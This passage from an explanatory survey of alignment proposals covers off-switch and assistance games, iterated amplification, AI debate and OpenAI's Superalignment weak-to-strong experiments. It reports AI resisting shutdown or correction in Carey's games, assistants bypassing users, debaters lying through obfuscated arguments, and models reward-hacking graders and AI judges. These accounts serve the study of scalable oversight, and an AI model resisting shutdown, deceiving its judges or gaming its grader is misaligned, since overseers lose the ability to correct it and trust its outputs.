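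In half of those games, or 5% of the total, the risky action loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. The other games yield at most 2 points each, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to follow it. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey the command, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it refuses. That yields 1 point in the 90% of games where the AI works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

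Even the hard-coded command fails if the AI can take a route that avoids the place where the command works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down makes a working AI shut down too. Compensating the AI for exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down solves the problem if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but not if avoiding the button slightly raises it, for instance because the AI can reuse the button's parts.

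Carey argued that people want a shutdown button for when something else has gone wrong, whereas the off-switch theorem assumes that the AI's probabilities are right. He wrote that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless designers can make the whole system free of such errors. He also found a flaw in Milli and colleagues' safeguard. An AI that can't tell a good action from a bad one will predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then take the bad action every time.

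Carey made up the 10% error rate, so his games show that this failure can happen but not how likely it is. He wanted a shutdown module that was small enough for engineers to verify and would work even if the rest of the program was faulty. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe one within the framework of assistance games, which he didn't reject. The later research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites his result as showing that an AI may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

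### Russell's reply

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in October 2022, in replies published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell thought that MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He wrote that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. With a sensible prior, he argued, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior excluded the exact truth but included a goal that would give people 99.9% of what they want, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

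Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning once it expects to lose more by gathering further information than it would gain from having it, which can happen before it is certain. He also expected that any learning rule anyone currently knows how to state would arrive at values so far from human ones that maximising them would destroy everything people care about.

As Astral Codex Ten concluded, the disagreement is mostly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that they can't correct. Russell is right that the paperclip AI has an absurd prior, but an AI with a good prior would still need a correct account of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and nobody has one. For example, a writer who spends the day drafting and deleting an article while swearing at the keyboard presumably doesn't want to spend the day that way. The faulty goal in Carey's game differs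 from the correct one by a single sign, but the 99.9% measures how much value people get, not how closely the AI's goal resembles the right one.

Yudkowsky's prediction that every known rule would be fatal goes well beyond anything he or Carey proved. Russell compared an AI that learns preferences to a program that calculates square roots. Writing the program is progress even if the programmer can't calculate the roots in his head. Yudkowsky agreed that learning preferences was probably much easier than writing them all down, and that this was progress towards an AI that never needs correcting. He denied only that it was progress towards an AI that accepts correction when it has learned the wrong thing. He has the better argument on that point, because in an assistance game the AI's willingness to shut down depends on its model of what people want, which may be wrong.

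*The Veto Variable* (2026) says that deference requires an AI with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are a sufficiently rational guide to what the AI should do. It also repeats the original paper's warning about other sources of information.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removed this assumption. Russell was again a co-author, so his own group found this limit too.

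In the main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows whether its code for deleting them is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

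If the AI always asks first, the user will refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth +2. The overall average is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. Their best possible average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, which they get when the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best policy therefore has the AI sometimes bypass a perfectly rational user whose interests it fully shares.

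Giving the user better information can make the best AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best AI always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the whole number, the best AI asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average score rises from 1 to 4/3. If the AI can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without lowering the score. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change the best AI from one that always asks to one that hardly ever does.

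These games are set up so that the AI acts alone only when that gives the user a higher score. This is harmful only if the score leaves out something the user cares about, which Garber and colleagues think is common. They don't know how often such situations arise outside examples designed to produce them. Their games still assume a rational human, a single round and no penalty for asking for advice. They credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original result depends on there being no such penalty. In the earlier table, an AI that is 99% sure gains only 0.1 points by consulting a perfect judge, so it would stop asking if each question lowered its score by 0.2.

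### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, computers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced an exponentially faster method that also allowed for imperfect humans. Even so, earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) went much further. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block and more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The person and the assistant share a score, which rises by a point for each correct block either of them places and falls by a point for each wrong one.

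A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely. The assistant's early guesses were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to do next to nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its neural network estimates which block belongs in each place, and another predicts what the human will do next. The program then searches through possible moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

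To train the AssistanceZero assistant, researchers needed a simulated human. Models that pursued the goal as efficiently as possible built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions poorly. The best simulated human combined planning with imitation of five people the researchers had recorded. Working alone, it needed 245 actions to build about 90% of a house. With AssistanceZero, it needed 179 actions and completed slightly more, and the assistant built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3%.

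Real people then built the same house with different helpers and rated each on a five-point scale. They gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it often inferred the mistake and removed the others.

The study is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants, and some evidence that an uncertain assistant takes correction well when little is at stake. It didn't test shutdown, so it provides almost no evidence about that. The training program also had the plan of every house it used and could mark each block right or wrong, but there is no comparable way to check an assistant's actions against human values.

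Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how developers might apply the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the judge would know the task, the assistant would gain less by deceiving the user and more by asking questions. This seems worth trying, but the judge's verdict is itself a reward, so the assistant might learn to aim for the judge's approval, as the o3 snapshots came to aim for their grader's.

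### Where the idea stands in 2026

Recent theoretical work on assistance games has found new limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there can be a limit to how confident an AI becomes about a person's preferences through ordinary inference from behaviour. Suppose a guest either drinks only tea or likes tea and coffee equally, and an AI gives each possibility a 50% chance. If the guest chooses tea, the AI can become only 67% sure that the guest drinks only tea, however rational the guest is, because a guest who likes both equally would choose tea half the time. The paper links this limit to resistance to correction, and studies a human and an AI who take each other's reasoning into account, as the teacher does in the paperclip example.

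*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows people's preferences to change from one round to the next, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. It proves that there are fundamental limits to learning the best assistance if preferences can adapt during the game. Adaptive preferences are probably the more realistic case, because an assistant that people use every day would surely change some of what they want.

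It is also unclear how to apply this approach to a language model, which doesn't store its goals as explicit statements. Russell objected in 2022 that this is a problem for deep learning rather than for AI in general, and that future systems might combine neural networks with parts that people program. AssistanceZero is a small example. But nobody seems to have trained a frontier model to play an assistance game, so it is untested whether goal uncertainty would make one easier to shut down.

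The claim that uncertainty makes an AI defer to people has been narrowed. The theorem is correct, but the claim holds only if the AI's model of people is roughly right and people know enough and judge well enough to be worth consulting. Even then, the AI may stop deferring once it can learn the same things another way. Some later designers therefore make corrigibility itself the goal, instead of expecting it to follow from doubt about some other goal. Russell's larger claim about provably beneficial systems of arbitrary intelligence remains unproved. To its credit, his group published many of these limits itself, beginning in the paper that contained the theorem.

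## Iterated amplification and debate (2018): using AI to help people check AI

An assistance game depends on a person who can tell a good plan from a bad one. For some tasks, such as designing an economic policy or defending a large computer network, nobody can reliably judge a plan by looking at it. Developers training an AI on such a task have to reward something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, which brings back the problem with Hibbard's smiles.

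In 2018 researchers at OpenAI published two designs in which AI helps people judge AI work. In iterated amplification, a person and several AI helpers work out an answer together, and a model learns to imitate the result. In debate, two AIs argue and a person picks the winner. Both are forms of scalable oversight, methods that let people judge AI work too hard for them to check unaided. Neither design requires anyone to write down a goal, so both suit trained networks better than the earlier blueprints do.

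### Splitting a hard question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person who can't compare the designs as a whole can put smaller questions to several copies of an AI model, such as which design costs more to build, which routes each serves badly, and how often each will break down. The person weighs the answers and gives a verdict. The model then trains on the original question and the verdict, so that it learns to produce in one step an answer that took the person and the copies many steps.

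At first the model answers at random, and the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those answers. It can then help the person with slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. If every question splits into five smaller ones, an answer after ten rounds depends on nearly ten million of the simplest questions, though nobody writes them all out. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers.

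The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. Even a small improvement, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one, gives the model something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies don't have to manage.

They tested the loop on five puzzles. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after many moves. For 12 moves, the question can be split into where the item is after 6 and where an item starting from there would be after 6 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct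 answers.

However, a hand-written program did the splitting, not a person. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They thought people probably could, but left "a convincing demonstration to future work".

### A game that liars should lose

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Their 2018 paper, *AI safety via debate*, describes a zero-sum game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which AI gave the most true, useful information.

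Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Because each debater makes the strongest point against the other, a short exchange can settle the question without the judge hearing the huge number of other possible arguments, such as those about beaches or rainfall. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a professional's move at Go can still see who won the game.

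The design depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters. Irving and his co-authors said that whether it is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

They supported it with a theorem from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. For a question of size 100, that might be 100², or 10,000 steps, which is easy for a computer. An exponential-time algorithm might need 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which is too many to be practical. A judge limited to polynomial time can solve the problems in a class called P unaided, and can check proposed solutions to problems in NP, which is probably a larger class. PSPACE, which is probably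 larger still, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect debaters will produce the right answer within a polynomial number of statements. For example, suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. She also has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. For all the numbers up to 2<sup>100</sup>, about 100 splits are enough.

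This is a real proof, but it assumes that the judge is a program that never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, can say which half is wrong only if he has counted the primes himself. Irving and his co-authors wrote that such arguments were "analogies only", but the arguments still gave them hope that debate "could resolve AI alignment without sacrificing model strength".

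Their confidence was moderate. They hypothesised that perfect play would produce "honest, aligned information far beyond the capabilities of the human judge", but said debate would need "extensive testing and analysis before the model can be trusted". The paper gives three reasons for optimism and ten for worry. One worry is that people may believe whatever they want to hear. Another is headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" None of the blueprints discussed so far included such a thorough list of ways it might fail.

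### Handwritten digits and film reviews

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, by taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognize digits from a few pixels, and it saw only the pixels the programs revealed.

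| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side's wins if the liar can change its answer | Honest side's wins if the liar must commit to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater had an advantage. When the judge saw four pixels, most of that advantage came from making the liar commit to one answer at the start. The test also favored honesty because the liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. It involved no language and no human judge.

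Amplification and some forms of debate need people to judge one piece of a problem without seeing the rest, an approach called factored cognition. Ought, a research organisation, tested this approach with people and described the experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote claims about them that were almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They backed each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and other experts added quotations against it. Each participant then judged a single step without seeing the review. An argument passed only if every step in it passed.

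The experiment covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55% when participants saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% with a further layer of smaller claims. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs for each layer after seeing the results. With other cut-offs, accuracy on the deepest arguments ranged from 55% to 67%. Rejecting all 49 claims would have been 51% accurate, because 25 of them were false.

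Some mistakes came from splitting up the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations referred to them as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation did.

Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, summarised the method as "brittle in its current form". Wei Dai later asked below the post whether this was Ought's final update and what it implied for alignment, but got no reply there. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a more practical use of the idea. People design and refine the steps, and language models carry them out to answer questions about scientific papers. But the paper reports that nearly all the ways of splitting tasks tried so far were still "fairly simple". People have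 therefore not yet shown that they can split up the kind of task for which Christiano wanted amplification.

### Yudkowsky's challenges

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) criticised amplification before OpenAI's paper on it appeared, working from Christiano's earlier descriptions. He printed Christiano's replies between his own paragraphs, so the disagreement is unusually easy to follow.

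Yudkowsky objected that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a room who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. The room as a whole may speak Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, if thousands of good people each do a small part of a huge calculation, their goodness has no effect on the result unless somebody understands what the calculation is for. He asked how people who start with only arithmetic and work for one day each could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspected they could do it only by running an AI program by hand without understanding it.

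Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do those kinds and combine them without introducing any. He thought the main disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he proposed to "actually run the experiment". Ought's study is the nearest thing to that experiment, but it was too small and too simple to settle the question.

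Yudkowsky's other main objection concerned imitation. He thought the proposal's central interesting idea was that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy too, but he argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the 19th-century master Shusaku than one whose play scholars can't distinguish from his. Developers might therefore need a dangerously powerful AI before they could make exact copies. Inexact copies would be easier to make, but might do harm that no one notices. For instance, a program could solve Rubik's cubes perfectly while also making the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals, and testing it on cubes would never reveal this.

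Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped that a smarter overseer with access to a model's inner workings could detect hidden side effects, and that other techniques could find situations where a model was likely to fail badly. He called both "hard problems" and said if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

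Language models have since weakened part of the imitation argument, because developers obtained useful, inexact imitations of human writing without first building a superintelligence. The concern about what an inexact copy might hide is as strong as ever. For example, good results from the o3 snapshots that prioritized satisfying the grader can mislead.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence", a much stronger claim than he demonstrated. He also recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use. Christiano accepted the difficulties as "legitimate", but argued that MIRI's theoretical research faced most of them too. He did not think anyone was "claiming to be done with the alignment problem".

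### The mistake that nobody can find

The most damaging criticism came from Christiano himself. *Debate update* (2020), which he wrote with Barnes, describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found various tricks, and the researchers found ways to counter several of them. For example, when a debater used a vague phrase and later claimed to have meant something else, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had gone since. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain an error, though neither debater knows where it is.

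An expanded version of one of their examples shows the difficulty. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two secret primes. Two debaters disagree about whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says it does and can prove it, because there are tests that show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The liar says it doesn't. He divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor.

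Exactly one of those million claims is false, since the smaller prime must be in one of the ranges. To identify the false claim, the honest debater would have to go a long way towards factoring the number, which is far beyond her ability. The liar doesn't know which claim is false either. Even if the judge could check a whole range at a time, 10,000 random checks would have only a 1% chance of finding it. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a liar can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge can't tell the two cases apart.

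Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool anyone for long. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them, so her failure to find the mistake proves little. They were more worried that they could construct similar arguments, without this weakness, for every physics question they had studied, including ones about icebergs and toy trains. They built these arguments from supporting claims that are each probably true if the liar's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in 1,000. The liar can then argue from several false premises without knowing which they are.

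Experts often have good reason to be confident in a conclusion but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Much of what they know comes from having seen many cases, and the same is presumably true of trained networks. An AI might know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the false step in an argument that doesn't resemble its own way of thinking.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could defend arguments far too large to write down, but they now called this hope "overly optimistic". If the debaters have only polynomial computing power, the set of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, where one party writes out a whole argument and the judge checks it using some random choices. Debate then adds little, because the debaters could write out their arguments in full for a checking program to examine. Barnes and Christiano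 thought that amplification had the same problem, because a person might split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

The experiments were informal, so they don't show how often a trained AI would argue this way. But a few clear examples are enough to show that an honest debater can't always locate the lie.

### Repairs to the theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power for problems that can be solved by a known procedure of manageable length. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might have to simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. In the new version, a polynomial number is enough, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many, because the honest debater can repeat the procedure and find the step where the dishonest debater departed from it.

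The new protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, one of the ten worries raised in 2018. If a process involves chance, a liar can describe a series of events that are each plausible but almost impossible together, such as 100 coin tosses that all come up heads. The original game had no good way to counter this.

Repeating a known procedure doesn't help against a liar who chooses how to split up the question, as the one arguing about RSA-2048 does. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, so an honest estimator no longer has to name the false one. The prover can then challenge a probability that looks wrong.

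Suppose a liar's argument contains 1,000 claims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. That implies about one false claim in total, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. To defend it, the liar would have to show that the estimator was badly wrong about a particular claim, but he can't because he doesn't know where the error is either.

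With this method, a dishonest estimator can also undermine a long, correct argument by lowering the probability of every step by 0.1%. The guarantee therefore requires a stability condition: roughly, that a correct argument still supports its conclusion when the probabilities of its steps shift slightly. Many proofs, as people normally write them, don't meet this condition because one wrong step invalidates them. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have arguments that do.

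All these theorems also idealise the person doing the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in formal work on debate the verifier is an efficient algorithm that consults a human only a few times. In that paper's own setting, a person does the checking and may make mistakes, so its guarantees depend on how often that happens. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, sets out what else has to be true before developers could rely on debate to make an AI honest. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says the sketch's assumptions concern obfuscated arguments, whether training converges and whether the AI explores enough.

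### Tests with language models

By 2024 language models could debate in words, and researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on problems where nothing was hidden from the judges, and found small gains or none. Elasky and colleagues conclude from this history that some of debate's apparent success came from debaters quoting useful passages to the judge. Quoting a hidden text doesn't test reasoning, which would be a superhuman AI's main advantage.

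Elasky and colleagues studied five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles where the judge could see everything. One model proposed an answer, and another copy of it could agree or object. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Elasky and colleagues measured how well the judge recognised both right and wrong answers, and compared its score with the one it got when the first model argued alone.

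| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its criticisms. In the bottom two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which debate needs many rounds to reach the power of PSPACE and is much weaker with only an answer and one criticism.

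Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the 2018 proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by using debate to train a model. At Google DeepMind, they gave competition-style mathematics problems to a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. When the model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its scores rose while its solutions got worse. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge ruled, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

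Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting reliability is more important than the two extra points because, on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without this limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such limits. They discuss a separate 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which also found that solutions improved while the critic learned to deceive the judge with false objections. The 2018 worry about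 training an AI to be convincing was therefore justified, at least for AI judges.

Debate has had mixed success with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. That is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

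Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several judges voted as a group, with some votes counting more than others. Irving and his co-authors had suggested both majority voting and extra weight for better judges in 2018, in case individuals proved too biased. Results varied with AI judges. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance.

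In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. Manipulative rhetoric on one side moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers chose debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But the result is direct evidence against the assumption that an opponent's scrutiny cancels out a persuasive style.

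### Where both ideas stand in 2026

As far as published work shows, researchers have abandoned iterated amplification as a way to train powerful AI. Nobody seems to have trained a leading model with the full loop, although the method's key assumption hasn't been refuted. The broader idea that people should use AI to help them judge AI is now common. Developers use models to score other models' answers during training, and OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment programme made AI-assisted evaluation part of a plan to automate alignment research.

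The case for debate has narrowed. The PSPACE theorem is still correct, but it no longer gives much reason to hope that debate will work when the debaters have limited computing power. The later theorems cover problems with a manageable procedure or a stable argument. In experiments, a single critic can help a weaker judge if the critic knows more and the judge checks its claims. This is useful but falls far short of supervising an AI much cleverer than any person. Researchers are still working on debate with public money. For example, the Australian government funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

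The researchers published their own bad results, which probably changed what happened next. Irving's 2018 paper left the problem of random processes open, and he helped solve a version of it five years later. Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments in enough detail for theorists to build a protocol against them. Irving and others had already raised the general problem in theory, but the physics debates showed that people could exploit it with ordinary arguments. Ought also published its weak results, but the reports it had mentioned on further experiments never appeared, so outsiders could not tell whether factored cognition had failed or its researchers had just moved on.

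## OpenAI's Superalignment programme (2023): a four-year deadline

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its Superalignment programme four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. Its researchers planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use an enormous amount of computing power to have it do most of the rest of the work.

### A helper instead of a solution

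Leike, Schulman and Wu had set out the plan a year earlier in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They knew of no method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. They aimed instead to build an AI that could make progress on alignment faster than people can. Researchers would train models with human feedback, train other models to help people give better feedback, and eventually train models to do alignment research.

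Early results were encouraging. People preferred answers from InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback, to those from a model 100 times larger without that training. Another model criticised its own summaries, and people who were shown its criticisms found 50% more flaws in the summaries. Leike, Schulman and Wu believed that, "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas", they could probably build AI aligned enough to advance alignment research substantially.

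Leike gave his reasons more fully that December in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that a research helper could be far more limited than a general-purpose AI, with no internet access, lasting memory or long-term goals, and could be worse than people at most things. It wouldn't have to be fully aligned, because researchers would distrust its work and throw away whatever they couldn't check. He also warned against getting carried away, since AI was not yet smarter than people and so "we’re not facing the real problems yet".

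### Four years and a fifth of the compute

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the programme in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). To align the first automated researcher, their team needed a way to train it on tasks that people can't judge. They hoped to use AI to help with the judging, as in debate, and to learn how models apply their training to tasks that nobody supervises. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

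AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarised the plan as building a trustworthy automated researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem, both within four years. The deadline is July 2027.

Leike and Sutskever opened the announcement with the goal of solving "this problem within four years". Further down, they described the aim as solving the "core technical challenges", called it "an incredibly ambitious goal", and said they might not succeed. They were still "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". In a footnote, they added that a solution has to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities. None of the earlier blueprints had such a clear deadline and test.

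Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". He doubted that anyone knew how to align a vastly smarter system, but he thought people only had to align the next generation of models, which is a much easier problem. His confidence therefore depended on each generation being able to help align the one after it.

The least hedged statement was about resources. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the four years.

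### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

Nobody can reliably label a million lines of complicated code as safe or dangerous. But an AI that can write such code may already contain the information needed to judge whether it does what the user asked, in which case people only have to extract that information. The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), tested this possibility by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

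They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label fresh examples, which it often got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. To find out how well the large model could do at best, they trained another copy of it on the correct answers. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

where "weak" is the small model's score, "student" is the score of the large model trained on its labels, and "ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 72% and 90%, the student has recovered (72 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 40% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 60% and recover nothing.

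The students came from the GPT-4 family and nearly always beat their supervisors, though by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Nearly 80%, by strengthening the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Better results by going through models of intermediate size |
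| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 points more, by first training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

The result in the bottom row is the worst and the most relevant to alignment, because developers use such predictions as the reward when they train a model like ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models, and called their remedies proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy. OpenAI saw the results as a promising start. It announced a $10 million grants programme for outside researchers alongside its summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023).

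The experiment was probably easier than the real problem. An AI trained on human writing gets very good at predicting what people will say, so it could learn to give whatever answer its human supervisor would give. The students had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The students had also probably read similar questions with good human answers during pre-training, whereas a future model won't have superhuman answers to learn from because nobody has written any. Burns and colleagues pointed out both differences.

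They also found that students often started to copy their supervisors' mistakes if training went on too long. The researchers could identify the best moment to stop only because they had the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches the similar theoretical conclusion that the supervisor must start out fairly accurate and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

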